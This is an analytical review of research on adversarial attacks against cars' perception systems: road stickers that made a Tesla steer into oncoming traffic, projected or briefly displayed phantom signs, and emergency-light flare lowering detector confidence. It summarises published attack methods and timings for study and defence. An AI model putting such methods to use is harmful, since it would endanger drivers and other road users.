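# Adversarial attacks on production cars: whether timing makes them more dangerous, and whether black-box access is enough

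## What the two questions ask, and how a car processes what it sees

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to what a machine-learning system senses, made to cause an error. Against a car, it can be a sticker on a stop sign, a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road, or laser light shone into a camera. Cars are vulnerable because they rely largely on neural networks to recognize lanes, signs and other vehicles, and these programs, which learn from example images, can go badly wrong on an input that no person would misread. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers, dates the start of this research to 2017. The earliest paper it lists held that there was "no need to worry" about the problem in self-driving cars. A year later, two other groups fooled camera-based detectors with physical objects.

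Experiments since then have left two questions open. The first is whether an attack that exploits a sequence of images does more damage than one built for a single image. It might, because a moving car acts on what it has gathered over several images. The second is whether an attacker can make a car unsafe without seeing any of its driving software, which matters because manufacturers keep that software secret. The best evidence on both questions comes from production cars, which anyone can buy, and from close replicas, which run real driving software or hardware but are not unmodified production cars.

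How much an error matters depends on how much of the driving the car does. The standards body SAE defines six levels of driving automation. At level 0 the car only warns or informs. At level 1 it controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road and is ready to take over. A level 3 driver may look away but must respond when alerted. Level 4 cars need no driver within set limits, such as one city, and level 5 cars would need none anywhere. Tesla Autopilot, Cadillac Super Cruise and openpilot, open-source software that can steer and brake many production cars, are all level 2. A misread speed limit misinforms the driver of a level 0 car, while a false lane line can make a level 2 car steer the wrong way. If a level 4 car makes the same steering error, there may be no driver to correct it.

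### From a camera frame to the brakes

A detection network turns each frame from the front camera into a list of objects. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a newer survey with the same short title, describes each entry as a triple of a box around the object, a label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. The software drops entries whose score is below a threshold. A hiding attack stops the car from detecting a real object or sign, often by pushing its score below that threshold. An appearing attack makes the car detect an object or sign that is not there.

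The tracker then compares the new boxes with objects from earlier frames, links those that match, and works out how each object is moving. Prediction extends these movements into the near future. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. Khan and colleagues point out that every stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

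Some systems replace most of this chain with a single end-to-end network that maps images to driving commands. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) classes openpilot's lane centring as end-to-end. By that classification, Shen and colleagues' 2022 claim that industry used such designs only for demonstration was already too strong when they made it.

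The car keeps a memory at several stages of processing. A basic detector treats each frame separately, but the tracker keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that this typically lasts less than three seconds. Prediction needs each object's past positions. Some production cars store a detected sign until they have driven past it, a design called spatial memorization. The car's own position also acts as a memory, because an error that moves the car half a metre to the left shifts the view in every later frame. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, so the car's reaction changes what its sensors pick up next.

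Because of these later stages, an attack can fool the network without fooling the car. An attack succeeds at the component level when the attacked model gives a wrong output, which researchers usually count per camera frame, and at the system level when the whole car shows or does the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on detection alone may succeed in up to 98% of frames without affecting the tracker's results. An error may also come too early to matter, since a detector that misses an obstacle far away can still find it in time to brake. When Shen and colleagues simulated stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

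### What makes an attack sequential

The basic recipe for an adversarial attack ignores time altogether. Chi, Msahli and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, a survey of 51 physical attacks, write it as an optimisation problem:

minimise L(F(x + δ), t) over δ, keeping the distance between x and x + δ below ε

Here x is the image, δ is the attacker's change to it, F is the network and t is the wrong answer the attacker wants. L measures how far the network's output is from t, and ε caps the size of δ. Such an attack is called non-sequential because it is designed to fool the system on one input at a time, without regard to earlier or later inputs.

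As a car drives towards a sticker printed with δ, its camera records a series of images, each from a different distance and angle. Sticker designers have long allowed for this, often by using expectation over transformation, which searches for a δ that works on average over many distances, angles and exposures. That average does not depend on the order in which the car meets the views. A fixed sticker designed this way is therefore not a sequential attack, even though a moving car sees it in a sequence of images.

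An attack is sequential if its design depends on time, whether through the order of inputs, the moment of attack, or what the system retains from earlier inputs. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving systems, describes driving as a sequence of sensor inputs x₀, x₁, …, x_T with a control output for each, and defines an attack as a mapping Ψ from one input to one altered input. An attack of this form is not sequential, even though the driving is, because Ψ treats each frame separately. A sequential attack would need a mapping that also takes in the time step or earlier frames.

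Time can enter the design in four ways, and a single attack may combine them.

- Optimising over many frames. The object on the road never changes, but the attacker computes it for a whole stretch of driving. Chi and colleagues describe work by Boloor and colleagues, who painted lines on the road in a driving simulator and, because a collision unfolds over time, scored each pattern over consecutive frames. This counts as sequential where order matters, for instance where the car's response to one frame decides what the next one shows.
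- Changing the stimulus. The attacker alters the signal while the car approaches. Xie and colleagues, in the same survey, projected a pattern onto a traffic sign and adjusted it frame by frame.
- Choosing the moment. The attack lies dormant until it can do most harm. Chi and colleagues report a sticker that becomes adversarial only when a particular sound shakes the camera and blurs its picture.
- Exploiting memory. A brief false input can outlast its cause if it gets into the tracker or the store of detected signs, and a real object can vanish from the car's records if the attack outlasts the tracker's patience with missing detections.

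These differ in what the attacker must do on the day. A sticker computed for an entire approach can stay on the road after the attacker has gone home, but a projection that follows the car needs equipment running on site as the car passes. A fair comparison of danger has to include what the attacker must do as well as what the car does. It also needs a better measure than the usual success rate, which is the share of samples on which an attack works. Chi and colleagues consider that rate inadequate for describing physical consequences, and they found no risk analysis in the literature to replace it.

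### What the attacker knows, and when

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's structure and parameters, and can compute how to change each pixel to push the output furthest towards the wrong answer. An attacker with grey-box access has part of that knowledge, or can read internal outputs such as confidence scores. An attacker with black-box access knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most observe how the system responds.

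Surveys draw the line between grey-box and black-box attacks in different places, which changes how many of each they count. In 2021, Jing and colleagues published an attack on the lane recognition of a Tesla Model S. Shen and colleagues classify it as grey-box because its design relied on scores from the model's output. Khan and colleagues classify it as black-box, as do Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, who allow a black-box attacker to know the model's input and output vectors. A passer-by can't read numbers inside the car's computer, so the stricter definition used by Shen and colleagues suits the question about access better.

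Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also distinguish knowledge of the model from knowledge of the rest of the vehicle. In most of the 21 studies they analysed, the attacker knew everything about the model and almost nothing about the rest of the vehicle. They conclude that hiding the details of the rest of the vehicle gives a manufacturer little security. The same evidence gives much weaker support to the idea that hiding the model is useless, because only four of the 21 studies took a black-box approach to the model.

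Designing an attack and carrying it out also require different kinds of access. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) lists four requirements that recur in the literature. Two concern design, namely access to the model's parameters and access to its output. The other two concern execution, which takes either direct control of the images entering the model, which requires breaking into the car's internal network, or a physical object in the right place on the road. An attacker could buy a car, take its computer apart, compute a pattern with white-box access, and then use it on a stranger's car of the same model with only a printed sheet. The white-box access used in the design doesn't make this attack impractical, but it does make "black-box" a misleading label, even though the attacker never breaks into the victim's car.

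An attacker without inside knowledge has three routes.

A transfer attack is computed on a public model, called the surrogate, and then used on an unknown model in the hope that both make the same mistakes. *AD²* assumes the strictest form of this setting, in which the attacker may use surrogates but may never query the target. Wang and colleagues call transfer the most realistic threat to commercial sign recognition, since the software is closed and nobody has a general way to reverse-engineer it. Marchiori and colleagues are more skeptical, citing evidence that simple alterations of the input, made without a surrogate, often work better.

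Repeated querying needs no surrogate. The attacker tries a change, observes the response, and uses a search procedure to choose the next change. This takes much more effort on a car than on a program running on a computer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the three cars that displayed speed limits did so only after passing the sign, so each query would require a drive and return little more than a yes or a no.

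The remaining route is to attack the sensor or alter the scene, which requires no knowledge of the model. A laser can feed false echoes to a lidar, the sensor that measures distance with light pulses, and a projector can throw a picture of a pedestrian onto the road. A good detector should report a person when the image contains one, so the attacker does not have to find a flaw in the network. The attacker does need equipment, a line of sight and, for some laser attacks, detailed knowledge of the sensor.

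### Enough for what?

"Is black-box access enough?" can mean three things, and the evidence for one says little about the others.

The weakest claim is that black-box access is enough to fool one function of one car. A single careful demonstration proves it if others can repeat the result. The claim covers any function, whether it steers the car or only displays a symbol on the dashboard.

Showing that black-box access is enough across most cars requires testing the same attack on several manufacturers' models, because makers train their own networks on their own data, choose their own sensors and add their own rules for accepting a detection. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar mostly assume white-box access. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that almost every attack on cars that fuse several sensors needed white-box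 knowledge of the network. A result from a camera-only car may therefore not hold for one that also has radar.

The most important claim for safety is that black-box access is enough to cause harm even with a driver and other safeguards present. Marchiori and colleagues argue that limited access makes attacks easier to notice, so human drivers can take over at the automation levels that still have one. The argument is plausible, but they ran no driving experiment to support it, and it assumes that the driver is watching and has time to act. An attacker who controls the timing also controls how much time the driver has left, so the question of access depends partly on the question of timing. The evidence for technical safeguards is equally thin. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of 48 papers propose defences that combine sensors, often without testing whether the combination would catch the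 attack in question.

### How few studies test a whole car

Most of the literature doesn't come close to testing attacks on a vehicle on a road. The surveys cover some of the same work, so their counts cannot be added up, but they show the same pattern.

| Survey | What it covers | Tests beyond the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 53 papers, mostly 2017–2021, giving 63 entries | 16 entries include a system-level test; three works used a real vehicle |
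| Wang and colleagues | Six earlier sign attacks shown to work physically | Two tried a commercial car, one model each |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | 21 papers reporting system-level failures, from a search up to January 2024 | Two used production cars; most of the rest ran in simulation |
| Khan and colleagues | 48 studies, 2019–2025 | 15 include some real-world testing |

A researcher can meet the "real-world testing" standard in the last row with just a camera and a printed sign. The stricter counts rely on very few experiments. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found only two production-car studies among 9,748 search results, and both are among the three real-vehicle works that Shen and colleagues list. One is the lane attack on the Tesla Model S. In the other, Nassi and colleagues projected images in front of a Tesla Model X and a Renault Captur fitted with a Mobileye driver-assistance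 unit. The true number of production-car studies is somewhat higher, because Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues left out papers that did not report how the vehicle behaved, and Wang and colleagues have since tested four production models.

Cost explains much of this. Shen and colleagues put the price of a research vehicle at about $250,000, not including a test track or the risk of deliberately causing a crash. Still, they found that every study in a comparable survey of attacks on drones tested the whole system, whereas a quarter of the entries on cars did. Among attacks on camera-based object detection, the most studied kind, 7.4% were tested this way.

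None of these surveys reports a comparison of a sequential with a non-sequential attack on the same production car. Readers can't derive one from the tables either, because they sort attacks by target, method, goal and attacker's knowledge, but not by timing. Chi and colleagues come closest to a timing category by rating how freely an attacker can choose when and where to strike. Khan and colleagues found no study of attacks that gradually degrade perception, and note that researchers favour attacks with immediate effects. In October 2026, *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* still described the evidence as fragmented across temporal dynamics, attacker access and end-to-end control.

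*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) comes closest to a direct comparison, because it varied both the attacker's access and the attack's duration. It studied a different kind of attack, in which another vehicle drives a slightly unnatural path so that the victim's software mispredicts where that vehicle will go. Black-box attacks did about as well as white-box ones, though they needed larger deviations from the normal path. Lengthening the attack, so that one manipulated path had to spoil every prediction over up to three seconds, lowered the average prediction error. This suggests that more time doesn't always help the attacker, but the experiment used recorded traffic, and no car reacted to the false predictions.

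## Stickers on the road against Tesla Autopilot

In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which described three ways to mislead a Tesla through its cameras. The team tested a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. One attack switched on the wipers in dry weather, another hid a lane line, and the third made the car follow a nonexistent lane into the path of oncoming traffic.

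Unlike a passer-by, the team had already broken into the car's Autopilot computer and held root access, meaning full control over its software. It also used this control to steer the car with a wireless gamepad. That was ordinary hacking rather than an adversarial attack, because the gamepad's commands bypassed the cameras and neural networks. For the camera attacks, the team needed root access only on its own car, to design and test the false inputs.

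### Wipers that ran in dry weather

Many cars detect rain with an optical sensor on the windscreen, but Tesla used the wide-angle front camera. A small neural network processed the camera's image and returned a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the glass was to be wet. If the number passed a threshold, the wipers could start.

With root access, the researchers could swap the camera's picture for one of their own and read the resulting score. Tesla had compiled parts of the network in a private format, so they could not read the network itself and calculate which pixels mattered most. Each attempt also took at least a second, which made two standard methods too slow: estimating each pixel's effect from repeated queries, and training a substitute network to imitate Tesla's.

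They settled on particle swarm optimisation, a search method that needs only the score. The program added each of 50 random noise patterns to the picture and recorded the score. It then shifted each pattern towards a mixture of that pattern's best version so far and the best version of any of the 50, and repeated the process. One search raised the score of a dry picture from 0.0113 to 0.8204 with changes that a person could hardly see. When the team fed this picture to Autopilot, the wipers ran fast.

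That picture existed only inside the computer. Nobody on a street can adjust every pixel a camera records, and even when the team confined the noise to a small patch, it struggled to reproduce the patch's shape and brightness in the real world. The team therefore ran the search with a television, which showed a pattern to the camera while a program adjusted the pattern using the score the car returned. The final picture had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

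This attack was non-sequential, since one still picture was enough and its timing did not matter. The team suggested that an attacker could put such a screen beside the road or on the back of the car ahead. According to Tesla's reply on Tencent Keen Security Lab's website, the television in the demonstration stood directly in front of the windscreen. The harm was small in any case, because the driver could set the wipers by hand.

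### Hiding a real lane line and adding a false one

One large network handled most of the car's visual tasks, including lane detection. For lanes, it produced an image in which each pixel's value showed how likely a lane line was at that point. Other software joined the pixels into lines, removed suspected false detections and kept a history of recent lanes. Root access again let the researchers insert altered camera pictures and read the resulting lane image.

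The team first tried a hiding attack, searching for changes on and around the left lane line that would keep the network from detecting it. Strong noise worked, but with weaker noise the network detected the line almost as well as before. On a real road, patches placed around the line removed it from the car's central display, which then showed only the right line. Those patches were the smallest change the team found that worked, and it thought a driver would still notice them. The team concluded that it would be difficult to hide a lane unobtrusively from a moving Tesla. It guessed that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

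A network that readily fills in a broken line might also mistake other marks for a line. The researchers added a few small squares to a camera image, and the network detected a lane with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the real lines stop and the car has to fill the gap. Autosteer, the Autopilot function that keeps the car in its lane, treated the stickers as a continuation of the right-hand line and steered the car into the oncoming lane.

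This appearing attack succeeded at the system level, and the attackers needed nothing at the site except the stickers. Its reliability is unclear because Tencent Keen Security Lab doesn't report the test speed, the number of runs or the number of failures. The team put much of the blame on the steering logic, which relied on lane recognition alone. A car that could tell that a lane led into oncoming traffic should have ignored it, however convincing the markings looked.

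### A search for the faintest marking that works

*Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021) formulated the sticker attack as an optimisation problem. It used the same car model, hardware and software version as the 2019 test, and five of its eight authors belonged to the same Tencent laboratory. The paper is therefore more a refinement of that test than an independent confirmation of it.

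The researchers located two pictures in the memory of the Autopilot computer, the camera image going into lane detection and the lane image coming out. They did not obtain the network's parameters. They described each candidate marking by eight numbers that covered its size, position, brightness and angle, how many marks there were and how far apart. Because the sizes and distances were in centimetres on the road and not in pixels, the researchers could lay out the winning candidate with real stickers. They scored each candidate x as follows:

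S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_perturb(x)

V_lane is the network's confidence summed over the pixels of the false lane, and V_perturb is the extra brightness summed over the pixels that the marking changes. The score doubles if the false lane is twice as strong or the marking is half as visible, and it is zero if no lane is produced. The researchers fixed the angle and number of marks and used five search methods to adjust the rest. Particle swarm optimisation found the highest scores.

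The researchers ran the search on five camera pictures, including one from an underground garage and one of a dirty corner. In each, the search found a marking that made the network report a lane where it had detected none before. The best scores ranged from 108 on the dirty ground to 579 on clean, bright ground, so the condition of the road made a large difference. The researchers then put stickers on a real road and recorded 60 lane images as the car approached. The false lane appeared in bright and dark conditions, and more readily at close range. In the researchers' own judgement, drivers would hardly notice the stickers.

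In the last test, the car approached a crossroads in Autosteer at an average speed above 40 km/h. Just before the junction, the software recognised the stickers as a lane and the car began to swerve. It ended up 5.1 metres off course, more than two and a half times its own width, and carried on in the oncoming lane. Nobody touched the controls. Jing and colleagues describe one such drive and give no success rate.

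The score S depends on one picture at a time, so this attack is also non-sequential, but its effect built up over time. Once the car had moved far enough left, the real centre line lay to its right, and the software accepted it as the right-hand edge of the lane. The stickers only had to start the error, and the real road markings then kept the car on the wrong side. An attack designed without regard to timing can therefore still cause a lasting error on the road. The attackers did choose the place carefully, using a junction where no real line contradicted the false one. Neither team tried a sequential design, so it is unknown whether one would have done more damage.

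### What the inside access was worth

Jing and colleagues call their setting black-box because they assume an attacker who owns a car of the same model but starts with no knowledge of its lane detection. However, the researchers read an internal lane image, so the attack is grey-box by Shen and colleagues' stricter definition, as are the 2019 tests.

Someone without that access could probably have found the cruder 2019 version of the stickers. The owner of such a car could see recognised lanes on the central display and watch where Autosteer took the car. The stickers were few and simple, and the idea of putting them where the real lines stop needs no calculation. Jing and colleagues considered working by trial and error, moving markings on the road and checking whether the car followed them. They rejected this as labour-intensive and error-prone, but did not claim that it would fail. Neither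 team reports trying it, so whether it would have worked remains a guess.

In the wiper search, each round tested 50 candidates at a second or more each, which took about a minute. If laying out stickers and driving past them took five minutes for each candidate, a round of 50 would take more than four hours. The road test would also return less information. A display shows only whether the car detected a lane, whereas the lane image shows how close a failed attempt came, and a search program needs that information to improve. Without access, an attacker could plausibly find a marking that works, but would have a much harder time finding the faintest one.

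Gaining access to Autopilot's software takes time, skill and money, and the amount needed changes. The Tencent team got root access through a security hole that worked on version 2018.6.1, and Tesla closed it in version 2018.24. A Tesla spokesperson, quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, said the work had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort and skill". Researchers from TU Berlin have since told a Chaos Computer Club audience that they extracted software from Autopilot hardware. They spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*, though that figure does not include the expertise of three doctoral students. But an attacker has to do this work only once, and can then use the result against every car that runs the same software until an update breaks the attack.

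Public software may replace some of this access. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) optimised patches of light on the road against three publicly known lane detectors, which mistook them for lane markings. In a real-world test, the attack made a car fitted with a Comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot, leave its lane. This is the closest newer attack to the Tesla stickers, but it is weaker evidence about secret software because anyone can download openpilot and test the attack on it first, and the researchers used it in their simulations.

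### Tesla's reply that the driver can take over

Tesla did not dispute that the stickers worked, but told Tencent Keen Security Lab that they were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. Deng, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as calling the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual", and notes that Tencent was a Tesla shareholder. When Jing and colleagues later sent Tesla their own findings, the company confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour in Autosteer, repeated that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

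Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, went further in Tesla's favour. He told FreightWaves that the stickers were a deliberate modification of the road, "more akin to a booby trap" than a bug, and that setting limits for such interference would be extremely hard. The comparison is fair as far as intent goes, but most booby traps on a road endanger every driver. These stickers exploit a weakness in the automated system and would have no effect on a person steering by sight.

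The tests firmly support one point against Tesla, that the driver was the only remaining safeguard in the 2021 drive. The car entered the oncoming lane and stayed there, and nothing in the system corrected the error. The tests can't show whether a driver would have failed to intervene, because the people in the car knew about the stickers and deliberately let it continue. Testing Tesla's claim would require drivers who did not expect an attack. A later study of openpilot, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), at least added simulated driver reactions and emergency braking.

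Jing and colleagues argue that the driver would have reacted too late. At around 40 km/h, they say, the car needed only 0.918 seconds to deviate by 5.1 metres, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds they cite for reacting to an unexpected event. The 0.918 seconds appears to be calculated rather than measured, because it is exactly the time a car at 40 km/h would need if it were already travelling at 30 degrees to the road. A car that started out straight would need a sideways acceleration of about 1.2 times gravity to move that far in that time, which is more than ordinary road tyres can provide. The real swerve must therefore have taken longer, giving the driver more time than the paper allows. This doesn't show that the driver could have prevented a crash, because a car can hit oncoming traffic well before it has moved the full 5.1 metres.

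Tesla's reply also assumes that someone is at the wheel, so it doesn't apply to cars that drive without a human at the controls. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the US road safety regulator counts about 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis in the fleet concerned.

### Newer Tesla software

Tesla's software has changed substantially since version 2018.6.1. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how version 12 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance package, switched to a single end-to-end network in 2024. Version 14 uses a model roughly 30 times larger. An end-to-end design may have no separate lane image for an attacker to read, and no fixed rule that makes the car follow the lane detector's output. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla has dropped Autosteer from new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America,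 where buyers now have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving if they want the car to steer.

There seems to be no published retest of the stickers on any later version. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles* (Jing, 2025), repeats the results from version 2018.6.1. It is therefore unclear whether the same markings would still work, or whether a new search would find others that do.

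The indirect evidence is mixed. *Tesla FSD v13 passes the 'painted wall test' while FSD v12 fails*, from the enthusiast site Tesla Oracle, describes an owner who drove two Teslas at a wall painted to look like a road. A Model Y with version 12 failed to stop, while a Cybertruck with version 13 braked in time. The cars also had different computers, so the software may not fully explain the difference. *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report reposted by Sina Auto, describes a US investigation, opened in October 2025, into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. The regulator was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing lanes against the direction of traffic. No attacker was involved in those cases, so they aren't evidence about stickers, but newer Tesla software can evidently still drive on the wrong side of the road.

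## Projected images, flashing lights and laser pulses

The Tencent team's stickers could not change once they were on the road. An attacker who uses light can choose when it appears, how long it lasts and whether it flickers. Light also suits attackers who have no inside knowledge of the car. Researchers have tried showing images to a Tesla and a Mobileye unit, using the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, and aiming laser pulses at the lidar of a moving car.

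### Phantom pedestrians and stop signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the Tesla Model X's Autopilot and the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that warns the driver but does not steer or brake. They use "phantom" to mean a flat picture of an object, projected or shown on a screen, that a car mistakes for a real one.

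On a closed road, the researchers projected a pedestrian onto the ground and drove the Tesla towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car detected a person and braked to 14 mph (23 km/h). A WIRED article, reposted by Ben-Gurion University as *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, describes a stronger reaction, in which a Tesla stopped for a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. The two accounts may concern different runs. A projected road sign also made the Mobileye unit show the driver the wrong speed limit. The abstract of an earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS* lists steering into the oncoming lane among the reactions. The projections worked at night, because sunlight would make them too faint.

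A screen avoids that problem. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) used a television to simulate a hacked roadside billboard. They took a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube and added a stop sign to one corner for half a second. As the Tesla approached on Autopilot, it recognised the sign and stopped in the middle of the road. The car had the newer of the two Autopilot computers the team tested. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the television stood in the road rather than beside it. The paper describes a single drive on a campus road, with no traffic behind the car.

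The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have revealed that nobody was standing on the road, but it still braked for the image of a pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car relies on the camera when the sensor readings conflict. Such a policy makes sense when the car might otherwise hit someone, but it also means that an attacker has to fool only one sensor.

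The attackers needed no knowledge of either system's software. An attacker who wants to show a phantom only briefly must know how long the car needs to see it, but can find out by showing pictures to a car of the same model and watching its dashboard. Unlike the Tencent team's access, this is strictly black-box.

### Whether brevity makes a phantom stronger

To measure how long a projected sign had to be visible, the researchers put a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla and projected stop signs onto it. They made 24 videos at 24 frames per second. The sign lasted one frame, or about 41 milliseconds, in the first video, two frames in the second, and so on up to a full second. It started at a different frame in each second of video, so that the result would not depend on how the projector and camera happened to be synchronised.

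The Tesla recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. That is 105 signs if each video ran once, though the longest durations had very few trials and the full-second sign had only one. The Mobileye unit reacted to much briefer images, lasting 125 milliseconds according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises the WIRED article. The Tesla might still occasionally recognise a shorter sign, because 416 milliseconds is the point at which its recognition became reliable. According to the team's project page, a 125-millisecond stop sign stopped the Tesla, but *Demo* gives 500 milliseconds for the billboard test. The 500-millisecond figure fits the exposure measurements better, and 125 milliseconds matches the Mobileye threshold.

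Kaspersky, a security company, says driving systems wait before acting on a detection because a system that reacted to every frame would brake for dirt on the lens. During that wait, a car at 60 km/h travels 2.1 metres in 125 milliseconds and 6.9 metres in 416. A manufacturer could defeat phantoms that last half a second by requiring a detection to last a full second, but the car would then react later to real pedestrians, and the attacker could show the picture for longer.

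These measurements don't suggest that a short phantom fools this car better than a long one. A shorter exposure is more likely to fail below the threshold, and above it the car recognises the sign whether it lasts half a second or a full second. The exposure test therefore comes close to comparing a sequential attack, in which the attacker fits the exposure to the system's reaction time, with a non-sequential one, in which the picture stays in place. A shorter exposure might still help the attacker against cars that retain a sign after it has disappeared.

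Showing the sign briefly helps conceal it, but half a second is long enough for anyone looking at the billboard to see it plainly, so the attacker also has to rely on people looking elsewhere. According to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, the team wrote a program that finds the parts of a video likely to attract the least notice and puts the sign there. The program predicts where people will look, so to find out how many drivers would miss the sign, the researchers would have to show it to drivers who did not expect it.

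An attacker can also hide a phantom without making it brief. *bAdvertisement* (2022) proposes altering a printed advertisement, such as one on a bus or billboard, so that a car detects a road sign in it while people see only the advertisement. The print needs no timing but leaves physical evidence, whereas a hacked screen goes back to showing ordinary advertisements.

Concealment could still make the outcome worse, because a driver who has not noticed a stop sign has no explanation for sudden braking and may take longer to decide to override it. The experiments tested only the cars' reactions, not the drivers'.

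As a defence, the researchers built GhostBusters, which checks a detected road sign using only the camera's images. Four small neural networks each examine one property of the sign: its surroundings, surface, brightness or apparent depth. A fifth model combines their outputs. The depth network compares successive frames. As the car moves, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, but everything in a flat projection shifts together. *Phantom of the ADAS* reports that the system caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms and took about 1.2 milliseconds per sign.

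Those results may overstate how well the detector works. The phantoms came from night drives past nine surfaces, and the team trained the networks on 80% of the pictures and tested them on the rest, so the test pictures resembled the training ones. Bricks and leaves distort a projection in ways that a smooth, bright billboard does not. Real signs are also flat, so depth is less useful for telling real signs from projected ones than it is for pedestrians.

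### Emergency lights and the confidence of a detector

In 16 documented crashes, Teslas with Autopilot engaged ran into parked police cars, ambulances or fire engines. Investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause, but the technical causes remained unclear. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), including Nassi, Mirsky and Elovici from the phantom study, asked whether the flashing lights might have helped to hide the vehicles. An earlier version of the work drew press coverage as EpileptiCar.

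The study was further from a test of production cars than its list of devices suggests. Jalopnik's *Flashing Lights On Emergency Vehicles Can Cause 'Digital Epileptic Seizure'* reports that the earlier version used five off-the-shelf systems, which were dash cams bought online, according to Government Technology's *Can emergency vehicle lights confuse automated driving systems?*. The 2025 paper lists models from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing, and adds a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a system from an unnamed "manufacturer C". All seven served only as cameras. The researchers ran the recorded video through four publicly available detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) and never tested the Tesla's own software or that of any other device. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to Tesla's detector.

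In one test, the Tesla's front camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, and emergency lights on the Civic's roof started flashing halfway through. While the lights were off, the detectors detected the car with a steady confidence above 0.9. Once the lights were flashing, three of the detectors' scores fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4. In another Tesla recording, SSD's confidence was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. A system that discards detections below 0.5 would have missed the car in the second frame.

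The detector's confidence swings because bright light scatters inside the lens and spreads a coloured haze, called flare, over the image of the vehicle. The haze comes and goes with the flashes, and it makes the car's colours differ from those the detector learned. To check this link, the researchers analysed the confidence scores for repeating rhythms and found a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second, which was absent while the lights were off. A light sensor pointed at the lights showed a peak at the same frequency. This is good evidence that the flashes drove the swings in confidence.

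How far the detection scores swung depended heavily on the lights and the surroundings. With a set of blue lights, Faster R-CNN still detected the car in 90% of frames at a threshold of 0.9. With red and blue lights, a fifth of its scores fell below 0.4. Scores also fell further in the dark. With a phone camera five metres from a Ford Fiesta, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. Even 0.59 would pass a threshold of 0.5, so the flashes did not always hide the vehicle.

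A tracker should bridge such dips, because it can keep an object on its list while the object's confidence score is low. At 1.3 flashes per second, a dip that follows the rhythm lasts less than 0.8 seconds, so a tracker that tolerated a one-second gap would keep the vehicle on its list throughout. Feldman and colleagues added three common trackers to Faster R-CNN, found that confidence fluctuated as before, and concluded that tracking does not solve the problem. Their test does not establish this, because the confidence curves do not show whether the trackers dropped the vehicle, which one would need to know to judge whether the car would fail to brake.

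It is also unclear whether the rhythm of the flashing adds to the effect. The main experiments compared flashing lights with no lights, not with a steady light of the same brightness. If flare in a single frame is enough to lower the detector's score in that frame, a steady light could be worse because it would leave no clear frames. The rhythm would matter if, for example, it made the tracker repeatedly drop the vehicle and start again, but the study did not isolate any such sequential effect.

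Feldman and colleagues suggest that attackers could switch on such lights at random places or when a chosen car comes near. The attackers would need only lights that anyone can buy, and no knowledge of the car's software. The researchers did not try this against a moving car. In response to their report, Tesla said its reward programme for security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote that it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency lights in some circumstances. This supports the safety concern but doesn't show that lens flare was the cause.

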